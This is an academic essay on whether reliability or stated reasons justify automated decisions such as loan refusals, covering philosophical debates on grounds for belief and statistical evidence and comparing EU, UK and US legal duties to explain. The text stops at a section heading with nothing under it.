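In 1971 Keith Lehrer challenged the usual view that a belief's basis has to be among its causes. He imagined a lawyer whose client almost everyone believes is guilty of a horrific murder. The lawyer has complete faith in tarot cards and comes to believe from a reading that the client is innocent. The lawyer then goes through the evidence again and finds a complicated argument that proves the client's innocence. The lawyer sees that the proof is valid, but the crime is so disturbing that the lawyer would not have found the proof convincing without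 the cards. Lehrer held that, although the cards caused the belief, the lawyer knows the client is innocent because the lawyer understands the proof.

Causal theorists disagree. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman replied that if the cards alone produced the belief, the lawyer does not know and is not even justified. Marshall Swain's version of the causal theory also counts grounds that would have produced the belief if the actual cause had been absent, but in Lehrer's telling the lawyer fails this test too.

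Both sides are partly right. If the cards had said "guilty", the lawyer would presumably have believed that instead, even with the same proof of innocence in the evidence, which is a strong reason not to rely on the lawyer's opinion of the next client. But the proof is a good reason to acquit this one, and the jury doesn't need to know about the cards. Similarly, the applicant's debts are a good reason not to lend to her, but they don't make the lender's next refusal any more trustworthy. Babic and colleagues want to show that people can trust a model, so the next decision matters to them, and they would say this is why they also require reliability.

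Their argument also requires less than Lehrer's. His lawyer has found the proof and understands it, whereas when software refuses an applicant and nobody at the bank has looked at her debts, the good reason for refusing her exists only in her file.

Relying on the right grounds may still not be enough. In 2010 John Turri described two jurors who both base a guilty verdict on the same strong evidence. One follows the evidence, while the other consults tea leaves to find out what it proves. The second juror relies on the right facts but has no sound way of drawing a conclusion from them. The welfare networks that used distance and patient type but applied them wrongly had a milder form of this fault.

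### Whether people know their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence that people often cannot report their motivating reasons, so it may seem unfair to ask for a machine's. In one study, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly. In another study, students watched a teacher with a foreign accent being either friendly or cold. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent and appearance more. They said these features had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike of him had lowered their opinion of the features.

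Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour largely by applying general theories about what usually causes what. They acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies did not show that people could never report accurately.

Recent work suggests that people can often report accurately how much different factors influenced their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked participants to make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or films, each described by nine attributes, and then to say how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. Reported and estimated weights had an average correlation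 of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Many participants had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices were less accurate than the participant, so people were probably not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

These results are compatible with the stocking study. Morris and colleagues displayed the attributes openly, and participants had no motive to hide what they cared about. A loan officer may therefore report accurately how much weight they gave to income and debts, but be wrong about whether the applicant's surname or clothes affected them. Discrimination cases mostly depend on influences like surname and clothes.

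In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue from such failings that critics hold AI to a double standard. Nobody expects judges and officials to give more than a short account of their beliefs and aims, yet a UK House of Lords committee said that systems with a substantial impact on people's lives should not be used unless they can give a "full and satisfactory explanation". Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but think it should require only the kind of reasons people give each other. A stricter rule could keep useful systems out of the fields where they would help most.

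Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that opaque AI may be as transparent as people are, but denies that this settles the matter. Human minds are opaque in fairly uniform and familiar ways, whereas AI systems vary widely, change quickly, and may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Familiarity matters because regulators know which human prejudices to look for. The point about uniformity is less persuasive in lending, where a single fixed model will probably treat similar applicants more consistently than fifty loan officers would. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, but only in two kinds of situation.

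Sarid and Ben-Zvi object to comparing people with black-box models. Like Hadfield, they treat brain activity as a cause and not a reason. A person who avoids a cake because they wrongly believe it contains milk has a motivating reason that other people can ask about, understand and correct. In this respect, they say, people are not black boxes. Officials sometimes lie or make mistakes, but lawyers can question them closely because they think much as lawyers do, and courts can investigate bad faith. Lawyers and courts cannot question an inscrutable model in this way. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that an accurate model may still be worth using, as long as agencies recognise what the people affected lose.

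Sarid and Ben-Zvi's argument answers the claim that human and machine opacity are the same, but it relies too much on questioning people about their reasons. The people in the stocking study answered every question and were wrong about why they had chosen as they did. The census case does not support the argument on this point either, because documents and other officials' testimony revealed the Secretary's real purpose.

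In a published reply, *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, Slosser and Olsen (2025) deny that motivation matters to justification. They argue that motives are hidden in the human mind and may have nothing to do with what legally justifies a decision, so only the quality of the justifying reasons counts. If any motivation is relevant, it is the institution's. An official explaining a decision must reconstruct the institution's reasons, not report personal ones. (The duty to give reasons is usually called "motivation" in French, but Slosser (2022) describes it as a duty to state the legal basis of the decision.) Slosser and Olsen think an opaque AI system could meet this standard if its reasons were as good as those people write.

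A refused loan applicant does need the bank's reasons more than the loan officer's private thoughts. But an institution can also give a false reason in place of its real one. In Department of Commerce v. New York, the Supreme Court rejected the department's official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it was contrived. If we judged explanations only by their quality, we would have to accept a well-written pretext.

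The point at which reasons enter the process also matters in practice. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: improving the decision, making it possible to challenge, respecting the people involved and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. Giving reasons improves decisions because people who know in advance that they will have to give them decide more slowly and carefully. A machine that produces reasons for users after the fact gets no such benefit. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think that machine explanations serve only to strengthen authority well, and they worry that such explanations can also manipulate people. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly warn that rational-sounding grounds for an unjustifiable decision can discourage people from contesting it. Babic and colleagues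 see the same danger in justifications, which can become "a sort of opiate for the masses".

Unreliable self-reports make motivating reasons hard to discover, but they don't make those reasons unimportant. Investigators can look for them without asking the decision-maker. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago about 5,000 invented CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with typically White names received about 50% more callbacks than equivalent CVs with typically Black names. This revealed a pattern across many employers but could not show why a particular employer had rejected a particular CV, because nobody can make a person decide the same case again without remembering the first time. A tester can do this with a model by changing the surname on a refused application and running the model again.

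## Reliability as a ground for accepting a decision

Most patients accept the result of a blood test without knowing how the laboratory produced it, because such tests are usually right. Some philosophers think people can accept an AI model's output for the same reason. If they are right, a bank might owe a rejected applicant evidence that its model is reliable, but not an explanation of how it works.

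The idea comes from an older dispute about what justifies a belief. Internalists hold that a belief is justified only if the person has access to the grounds for it. Externalists hold that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the person knows nothing about that process. In 1980 Laurence BonJour tested externalism with the imagined case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Externalists seem committed to calling this belief justified, while internalists consider it no better than a guess.

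### Computational reliabilism

*Beyond Transparency: Computational Reliabilism as an Externalist Epistemology of Algorithms* (Durán, 2026) applies externalism to software. Durán holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable system produced it. He opposes the view that they are justified if someone has shown how the algorithm arrived at the output and they have reason to think this is correct. A reliable system gives true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time across "an appropriate range of cases". Its record is evidence of reliability, but reliability itself is the tendency to get such cases right, including those that have not yet come up.

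Durán groups the signs of reliability into three types:

- **Technical performance** covers how developers collected the data, tested the system and corrected its errors. Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses, failed here.
- **Scientific practice** covers whether the system draws on expert knowledge and accepted theories.
- **Social assessment** covers whether the relevant scientists have debated the results, tried to replicate them and compared them with what they already know.

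No indicator is sufficient alone, and Durán does not say how to rank them when they conflict.

For Durán, transparency is internal because it concerns the inside of the algorithm, whereas "internal" usually refers to the mind of the believer. A doctor who has read a good validation study has access to grounds for believing the output, and these could satisfy a traditional internalist even though the study doesn't examine the model's inner workings. Norman has no such grounds. The dispute about AI is therefore mostly about which grounds people need, rather than whether they need any. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* addresses a similar question about a doctor's belief that a sepsis predictor is trustworthy.

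In an earlier paper, *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue against relying on transparency. They point out that a program which explains a model may be opaque too, so a doctor who trusts its heat map may still be relying on something opaque. This is a fair objection to anyone who accepts an explanation without testing it, but it is weaker when people can test the explanation, for example by removing two defaults from a loan application and running the model again.

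In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues point out that Durán and Jongsma call transparency unnecessary in one place and necessary but insufficient in another. Durán and Jongsma reply in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) that their approach is a genuine alternative to transparency and that their list of indicators is open-ended. On the most consistent reading, transparency is one route to a justified belief, useful where available but not required.

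Durán's main example shows how much a judgment of reliability depends on the other indicators. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photos to separate people who were wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions. Its AUC was 0.954, which means it would rank a random photo from the first group above a random photo from the second about 95% of the time. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so they concluded that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán still calls the network unreliable, because its categories have no connection to psychology, criminology or law.

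That verdict is right, but it comes from asking whether the shape of a face could have any bearing on whether someone is a criminal, not from an error rate. That question is about domain reasons. Under computational reliabilism, a user can accept a particular output without such reasons, but experts still need them to decide whether the system deserves trust.

### Treatments that work before anyone knows why

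Medicine offers the best precedent for accepting results without explanations. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and that they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood after half a century of using it. Convincing explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved it.

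London concludes that careful testing is a better guide than explanation where causal knowledge is incomplete, and that insisting on simpler models when more accurate ones exist will cause avoidable deaths. But London would restrict each model to the tasks it has been tested for, as regulators approve drugs for particular conditions. On this view, the pneumonia model accurately predicted that asthma patients were at low risk under existing care, and the mistake would have been to use those predictions to decide their treatment.

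Véliz and colleagues reply that aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. The evidence often differs too. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, but a test on old records measures only whether a model's outputs match the recorded answers. London accepts this point and wants prospective trials that compare a model with standard care before hospitals adopt it.

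Reliability is harder for lenders to measure, because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Their ordinary records therefore cannot show how many refusals were mistaken. A lender could estimate the number by accepting a random sample of applicants whom the model would reject, but it would lose money on those who defaulted.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue in *Beyond Explainability* that regulation should centre on validation, which checks that outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They would allow opaque systems that pass, subject to audits, and might ban some that are both opaque and unreliable. They also warn that validation must not become an excuse for opacity, and they extend it to fairness and compliance with the law. Once extended in this way, validation can no longer replace reasons, because checking a credit model's compliance requires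 knowing which facts the law permits it to use.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, propose that domain experts certify systems by checking predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of explaining opaque models after the fact. They separate trust, a psychological confidence, from reliance, which needs only consistent and verifiable performance. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, however, argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI more accurate and help doctors justify their decisions. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, rejects the demand for full transparency because human minds are opaque too, but still asks developers for sufficiently faithful explanations, along with accuracy, expert validation, collaboration with scientists and monitoring.

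### Reliable on which cases?

A system has no single rate of reliability, because the rate depends on the cases it receives. Suppose a benefits model is right in 99.5% of ordinary cases but only 50% of those in which one particular condition decides the outcome. If the second kind makes up a share *q* of all cases, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.995\,(1-q) + 0.5\,q$$

The model is 99.0% accurate when *q* is 1%, but only 79.7% accurate when *q* is 40%. The welfare-benefit networks had the same fault when the outcome of a claim depended on distance.

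The mix of cases can change between places. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but Durán reports that only a fraction of its outputs matched the best judgement of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. This disagreement removes one reason for trusting the software there, but does not prove that it was wrong. The mix can also change over time. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that correctly predicts more severe cancers in a postcode with a toxic factory. If the factory shuts down five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may start to overestimate the severity of cancers there. Some patients would then have unnecessary surgery, and this would be hard to spot.

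Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally, and that repeated failures can make a once reliable system unreliable. A defender can also say that the benefits model was never reliable in the required sense, because an appropriate range of cases would have included those decided by distance. This is a good reply, but someone must still decide which range is appropriate. The model is excellent for applicants as a whole but useless for those who fail only the distance condition. A woman whose husband is an out-patient nearby belongs to both groups.

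Lawyers call this the reference class problem. *Statistical Evidence* (2013) sets it aside partly because it affects ordinary evidence too. For example, a witness who is right 70% of the time overall may do much worse at night. So the problem is not unique to AI, and it can be solved for a legal benefit because the statute lists the conditions, and a tester can measure accuracy on cases where the outcome depends on each one. The official who handles a claim may then rely on the results without examining the model. But the tester had to know the legal reasons to choose the cases. Sullivan similarly demands evidence that links a model to the world, which the tester has to find outside the model.

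Even within the right group, an error count gives every error the same weight, however serious it is. Durán notes Paul Humphreys's worry about errors that are too rare to affect the statistics but serious enough to matter. A dosing program that makes one fatal error in 10,000 cases may be worse than one that makes a hundred harmless errors.

### The gatecrasher

Even if the figures are accurate and describe the right group, they may still be a poor ground for a decision about one person. *The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence* (2015) quotes the standard example, which comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. A thousand people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and they sue one spectator, A, for the price of admission.

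The probability that A did not pay is 501 in 1,000. Civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely true than false, so the organisers should apparently win. They could then sue everyone else on the same evidence and win every time. Together with the 499 fees already paid, they would have 1,499 fees for 1,000 seats.

Many people think it would be wrong to hold A liable on the probability alone, even if the margin were much wider. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 spectators did not pay. The probability rises to 99.9%, and a court that held all of them liable would make only one mistake. Courts often accept eyewitnesses who are much less reliable than that. But the one spectator who paid would lose along with the others, because none of the evidence concerns what any of them did at the gate.

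Philosophers have tried to identify what the figure lacks. Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, surveys the main proposals, which apply to the rodeo as follows:

- **A causal link** (Judith Jarvis Thomson). If a witness saw A climb the fence, A's climbing caused the testimony. A's failure to pay has no such connection to the figure offered against A in particular.
- **Sensitivity** (David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher). If A had paid, the witness would probably not have reported a climb. The count of non-payers would have been 998 instead of 999, and A would still have lost.
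- **Safety** (Duncan Pritchard). The verdict could easily have been wrong. As with a winning lottery ticket, very little would have to change for A to be the one who paid.
- **Normic support** (Martin Smith). If the witness is wrong, something must explain it, such as a lie or bad light. If A turns out to be the one who paid, there is nothing to explain.
- **Knowledge** (Clayton Littlejohn and Sarah Moss). A court should know that A is liable, and the figure gives it only a high probability.

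Enoch and colleagues also ask why a court should care about any of these properties if ignoring statistics makes its verdicts less accurate. Part of their answer concerns incentives. If a court will fine everyone in a crowd because most of them gatecrashed, paying for entry no longer protects anyone from a fine, so people have less reason to pay.

Ross rejects a general ban on such evidence, because a ban can also be unjust to the person who was harmed. Many workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, had several employers who negligently exposed them to it, and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused the disease. In *Fairchild* (2002), Britain's highest court allowed them to claim against employers who had materially increased the risk. Lord Bingham thought any injustice to the employers was "heavily outweighed by the injustice of denying redress to a victim". *Sindell v. Abbott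 Laboratories* concerned DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage that caused cancer in the daughters of women who took it. Decades later, the daughters could not identify the manufacturer, so a California court divided liability by market share.

Market-share liability also limits the unfairness to defendants. A company that made 65% of the pills pays about 65% of the total damages, which is roughly the harm it caused. Under the ordinary rule, a bus company that ran 65% of the buses on a route would pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus.

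These cases do not justify a general use of statistics. The claimants had evidence that each defendant had been negligent and needed the figures only to fill a gap about causation, whereas nobody has shown that A did anything wrong.

A model's score may be better evidence than the rodeo figure. Suppose a fraud model flags a family because the childcare hours they claimed exceed the nursery's records. If the claim had been honest, the hours would probably have matched and the score would have been lower. Another model might flag the family for their income and nationality, but it would give the same score to an honest family with the same income and nationality. The two models could have identical error rates, so a reliability figure alone cannot show that a score is evidence about this family. Someone also has to find out what the score depends on.

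### Believing an output and acting on it

Most people would happily bet that A did not pay, but they resist making A pay again on that basis. Durán and Jongsma draw the same distinction in medicine. They think reliability can justify a doctor in believing a result but cannot alone justify acting on it. As Véliz and colleagues put it, a doctor may be justified in believing that a patient has cancer without being justified in giving chemotherapy.

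Durán and Jongsma's example is a model that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups are trying to be safe. If *H* is the harm of leaving an infection untreated and *S* the harm of needless antibiotics, treating is better when the probability of infection exceeds

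$$\frac{S}{S+H}$$

A doctor who considers an untreated infection nine times as bad as needless antibiotics will treat when the risk of infection is above 10%, while one who considers it three times as bad will treat only above 25%. If the model correctly estimates the risk at 20%, the first doctor treats and the second waits, and making the model more reliable would not settle their disagreement.

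Some outputs already contain a choice of this kind. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* notes that Watson sorted chemotherapy regimens into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", although regimens can differ in how they trade a longer life against comfort. A patient who cares more about comfort needs to know which trade-off the software made. Durán and Jongsma suggest that such systems should list several suitable treatments for the doctor and patient to discuss.

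### Where reasons are still owed

Reliability is enough to accept a system's decision when people can catch a mistake before it harms anyone. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19. Scientists then debated whether the drug would weaken some patients' defences against other viruses, and tested it further. They needed the system to produce promising candidates, not to justify a prescription. A hospital can let an opaque model choose which scans a radiologist reads first if the radiologist reads them all soon enough.

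Reliability can also be a sufficient ground for believing a diagnosis if the system was tested on patients like the one being diagnosed. The patient normally wants the same thing as the doctor and can refuse treatment. The doctor still owes the patient reasons for the treatment, because the choice of treatment depends on what the patient values.

A loan refusal goes against what the applicant wants. The gatecrasher objection has less force here, because the refusal rests on a forecast rather than a finding of wrongdoing, and any forecast has to rely partly on how similar people have behaved. But if a default score of 0.8 is accurate, 20 in every 100 applicants with that score would have repaid. Even if its error rate is low, the lender owes them a defence of the facts it counts and of its threshold, and has to consider whether an illness should excuse two defaults.

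An accusation of fraud, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, requires the most justification. A reliable score could be a good reason to open a family's file, if the score uses facts that may lawfully be used, but a demand for repayment has to be based on what the file shows. If the file shows nothing wrong, the family is in A's position, even if 99.9% of families with the same score have committed fraud.

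## What legal duties to explain require

A lender may have a legal duty to explain a refusal even if its model is very reliable. Some duties require an explanation that accurately describes the system behind the decision, and others require one that the person can understand. Courts and public authorities usually have to state a legally valid ground for the decision. The table compares six duties as they stood in December 2026.

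| Duty | In force? | True of the system? | Intelligible to the person? | Legally valid ground? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not on the EU court's present reading |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Since 20 November 2026, through national laws | Implied | Yes | Disputed |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Since 2 August 2026, but perhaps for very few systems | Implied | Yes | Not expressly |
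| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Yes | Not expressly | General information | No |
| US Regulation B | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Courts' and authorities' duty to give reasons | Yes | No account of the judge's thinking | Yes | Yes |

None of the six clearly asks for all three things.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. A lender that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

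For some years credit agencies argued that Article 22 did not apply to them, because they only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2023 in a case about the German agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender, in the words Górski quotes, "draws strongly" on it. If the agencies' argument had succeeded, the agency would have owed the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not have given one because it would not have known how the agency reached the score.

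In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what a credit agency must disclose. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a bad credit risk. When she asked how the assessment was made, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal it was supposed to explain.

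An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought the agency should disclose the woman's data, its formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. In the expert's view, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

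The Court of Justice held instead that the agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and the complexity of the calculation did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain any difference between its real assessment and the one it had sent her.

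The words "actually applied" make this a duty of faithfulness, but the suggested explanation could meet it while giving very little information. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, read the judgment as favouring a counterfactual explanation of the individual score. "You would have got the loan if you had earned 100 euros more a month" may be true without revealing a rule that penalises repaid defaults.

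The customer also has no easy way to find out whether an explanation is true. The Viennese court had worried that a company could supply false information, but the Court of Justice did not give her a separate right to the material she would need to check it. The Court did limit the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria therefore could not keep its rule generally denying access whenever a trade secret was at stake. In practice, the customer depends on an authority or a court to check whether an explanation is true. Bauer and colleagues propose a trusted intermediary between scoring companies and consumers that would report on how the models work.

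### The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, regardless of whether a loan officer or the software made the decision. The borrower can request "a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment", including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The borrower can also express a view and ask for a review. The directive's preamble, which Bauer and colleagues quote, adds that the explanation should cover the main variables.

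Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. A directive works through national legislation, so borrowers have to rely on their own country's version.

Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if the system only assists a human decision-maker. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

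It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed many of the Act's rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment, employment and education among the uses affected. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set out the duties of their providers and users. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it still applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

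Article 86 may nevertheless have little effect before 2 December 2027, when the postponed rules start to apply to these uses, for two reasons. First, the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems are among those postponed. Second, the amending regulation applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III applied only if the systems' designs later change significantly. Read literally, this would exempt nearly every hiring or benefits model now in use from Article 86 as well. Systems intended for public authorities would have to comply by 2 August 2030.

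The literal reading can reasonably be disputed, because the regulation's preamble describes the exemption as a grace period that spares providers new requirements and certification, and an explanation to a rejected jobseeker has little to do with either. But the operative text refers to the whole Act, so an employer relying on the literal reading would have a respectable defence.

Article 86 probably gives borrowers no additional right. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it in credit scoring.

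The GDPR may change too, because the European Commission has proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes would simplify Article 22 (Sargeant, 2026, *Mind the Gap*). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*), and negotiations with the other EU institutions were to follow (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until they agree, the present text of Articles 15 and 22 applies.

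### Narrow and broad readings

The long dispute over whether the GDPR gives a right to an explanation arose from the regulation's wording. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and does not create obligations on its own. The binding articles refer to "meaningful information". On the narrowest reading, companies only had to tell people that they used an automated system and, in general terms, how it worked.

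National courts often preferred a general explanation. Górski reports that the Amsterdam court of appeal required disclosure of the weights that factors carried across all cases, but not of their weights in the individual case, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. The Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case wanted both disclosed.

The judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* largely ended this part of the dispute. Loredan calls it an unexpected resolution in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*. The Court of Justice recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" both of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for the person. A company that publishes only its average weights does not explain that result.

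The broad reading, which Górski defends, also requires the lender to give a legal justification. The wording of the Consumer Credit Directive gives this reading some support, since it requires an explanation of the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. Górski also relies on guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, under which companies should explain why they consider the categories of data pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision.

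The guidelines are the best evidence for the broad reading, because a lender that reports only that two repaid defaults added 0.3 to the score has not explained why they are pertinent. But guidelines do not bind the courts, and showing that a factor is pertinent requires less than a full legal argument. The directive's reference to effects could mean only how strongly the score influenced the refusal, and the Court of Justice's phrase "actually applied" covers bad rules as well as good ones.

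Another difficulty is that a private lender, unlike a court ordering someone to pay, does not ordinarily need a legal ground for its decision. It may generally refuse a loan for any reason the law does not forbid. The broad reading therefore requires a legal standard that the refusal has to meet. The Consumer Credit Directive supplies part of one by limiting creditworthiness assessments to relevant and proportionate financial information, but it does not settle how many creditworthy applicants a lender may turn away.

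The right to a review may bring borrowers closer to a justification than the right to an explanation does. An applicant could argue that an illness caused the defaults and that they have since repaid the debts. The employee reviewing the refusal would then have to decide whether this matters. The directive does not specify how fully the lender must answer, so a dispute about the broad reading is likely to arise during the review.

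### The United Kingdom

The UK has moved in the other direction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Sargeant explains that companies may now make automated decisions by default, and that the strongest restrictions apply only if a decision uses special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Those restrictions might not cover a model that uses a postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity. The government acknowledged that more automated decisions could lead to discrimination but considered the risk proportionate.

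Companies must still inform people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement", a phrase the Act leaves largely undefined. Sargeant fears that companies will add a token employee to avoid them. Even with the safeguards, people learn less than they need to, because general information about a system does not show them what to dispute.

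British courts may take account of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but do not have to follow it. Consumers in the UK generally have no right to know why they were refused credit, so Sargeant proposes such a right, based on an American model, that would apply whether a person or a machine made the decision.

### Adverse-action notices in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they take "adverse action", such as refusing a loan. Under Regulation B, a lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards, so a notice that a score of 0.8 exceeded the threshold would be insufficient.

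The official commentary on Regulation B contains an unusually clear rule of faithfulness. The reasons a lender gives must describe factors it actually considered or, if it used a scoring system, actually scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness, as in the commentary's example of a car's age.

The interventional version of SHAP fits this rule better than the observational version. In the earlier example of a model that read only postcodes, the observational version gave income a share of 0.4 because income correlated with postcode. A lender that named income on the notice would be reporting a factor it had never scored. The interventional version gave income a share of zero.

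But the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. According to the commentary, it may write "length of residence" instead of saying that the period was too short. This can mislead applicants. Winnie Taylor described an old scorecard that gave fewer points to someone who had lived at an address for three years than to someone who had just moved in. An applicant who lost points this way and read "length of residence" would probably decide to stay put, although moving would have raised their score immediately.

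The commentary also leaves lenders some choice about which reasons count as principal. They may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who only just qualified. The refused borrower's low income added 0.2 to the risk score compared with the average applicant. If most people who only just qualify have equally low incomes, income would not count as a reason under the second comparison. Both notices would be accurate, but the applicant would get different advice from each.

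In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, issued a circular stating that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even if their models are too complicated to understand. A second circular in 2023 warned lenders against picking the nearest item from the sample form if it did not reflect the actual reason. The Bureau can withdraw such guidance far more easily than it can change a regulation, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents. Whether or not the two circulars still represent its policy, the duty to state the factors actually scored comes from Regulation B and its commentary, which make no exception for complex models.

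Sargeant argues that the duty also discourages discrimination, because lenders know in advance that they will have to explain their decisions. This is plausible for a factor a lender would be embarrassed to name. It is less plausible for a proxy such as "length of residence", because an applicant who is given that reason can't learn from it which groups move house most often.

### The refused loan under two regimes

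Suppose the borrower with a monthly income of 900 euros, a stable job and two recent defaults had applied in the United States. The central part of a lawful notice could be very short:

> We are unable to approve your application. The principal reasons for our decision are:
>
> - Delinquent past credit obligations
> - Income

The lender would add a standard statement about discrimination and name its supervising agency. The notice does not mention the software, the score or the threshold. It does not show that the defaults counted for more than the income, or what would have changed the result. The applicant could not tell from it whether repaying the old debts had made any difference.

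In the European Union, a borrower who asked for an explanation might receive something like this:

> We used software to estimate the risk that you would not repay the loan. It used your income, employment and credit history. Your two recent defaults raised the estimate most. Your low income also raised it, and your stable job lowered it. We refused your application because the estimate was above our limit. We would have accepted it if you had earned 100 euros more a month. You can tell us your views and ask a member of staff to review the decision.

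This is much more informative, but the borrower has to request it, whereas the American lender must send its reasons or offer to. The notice also doesn't justify the decision, because the lender has not said why defaults that the borrower has repaid should count, how often people with this score actually fail to repay, or why it set the limit where it did. Neither notice could mention the illness, because the software had no information about it.

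### The duty of courts and public authorities

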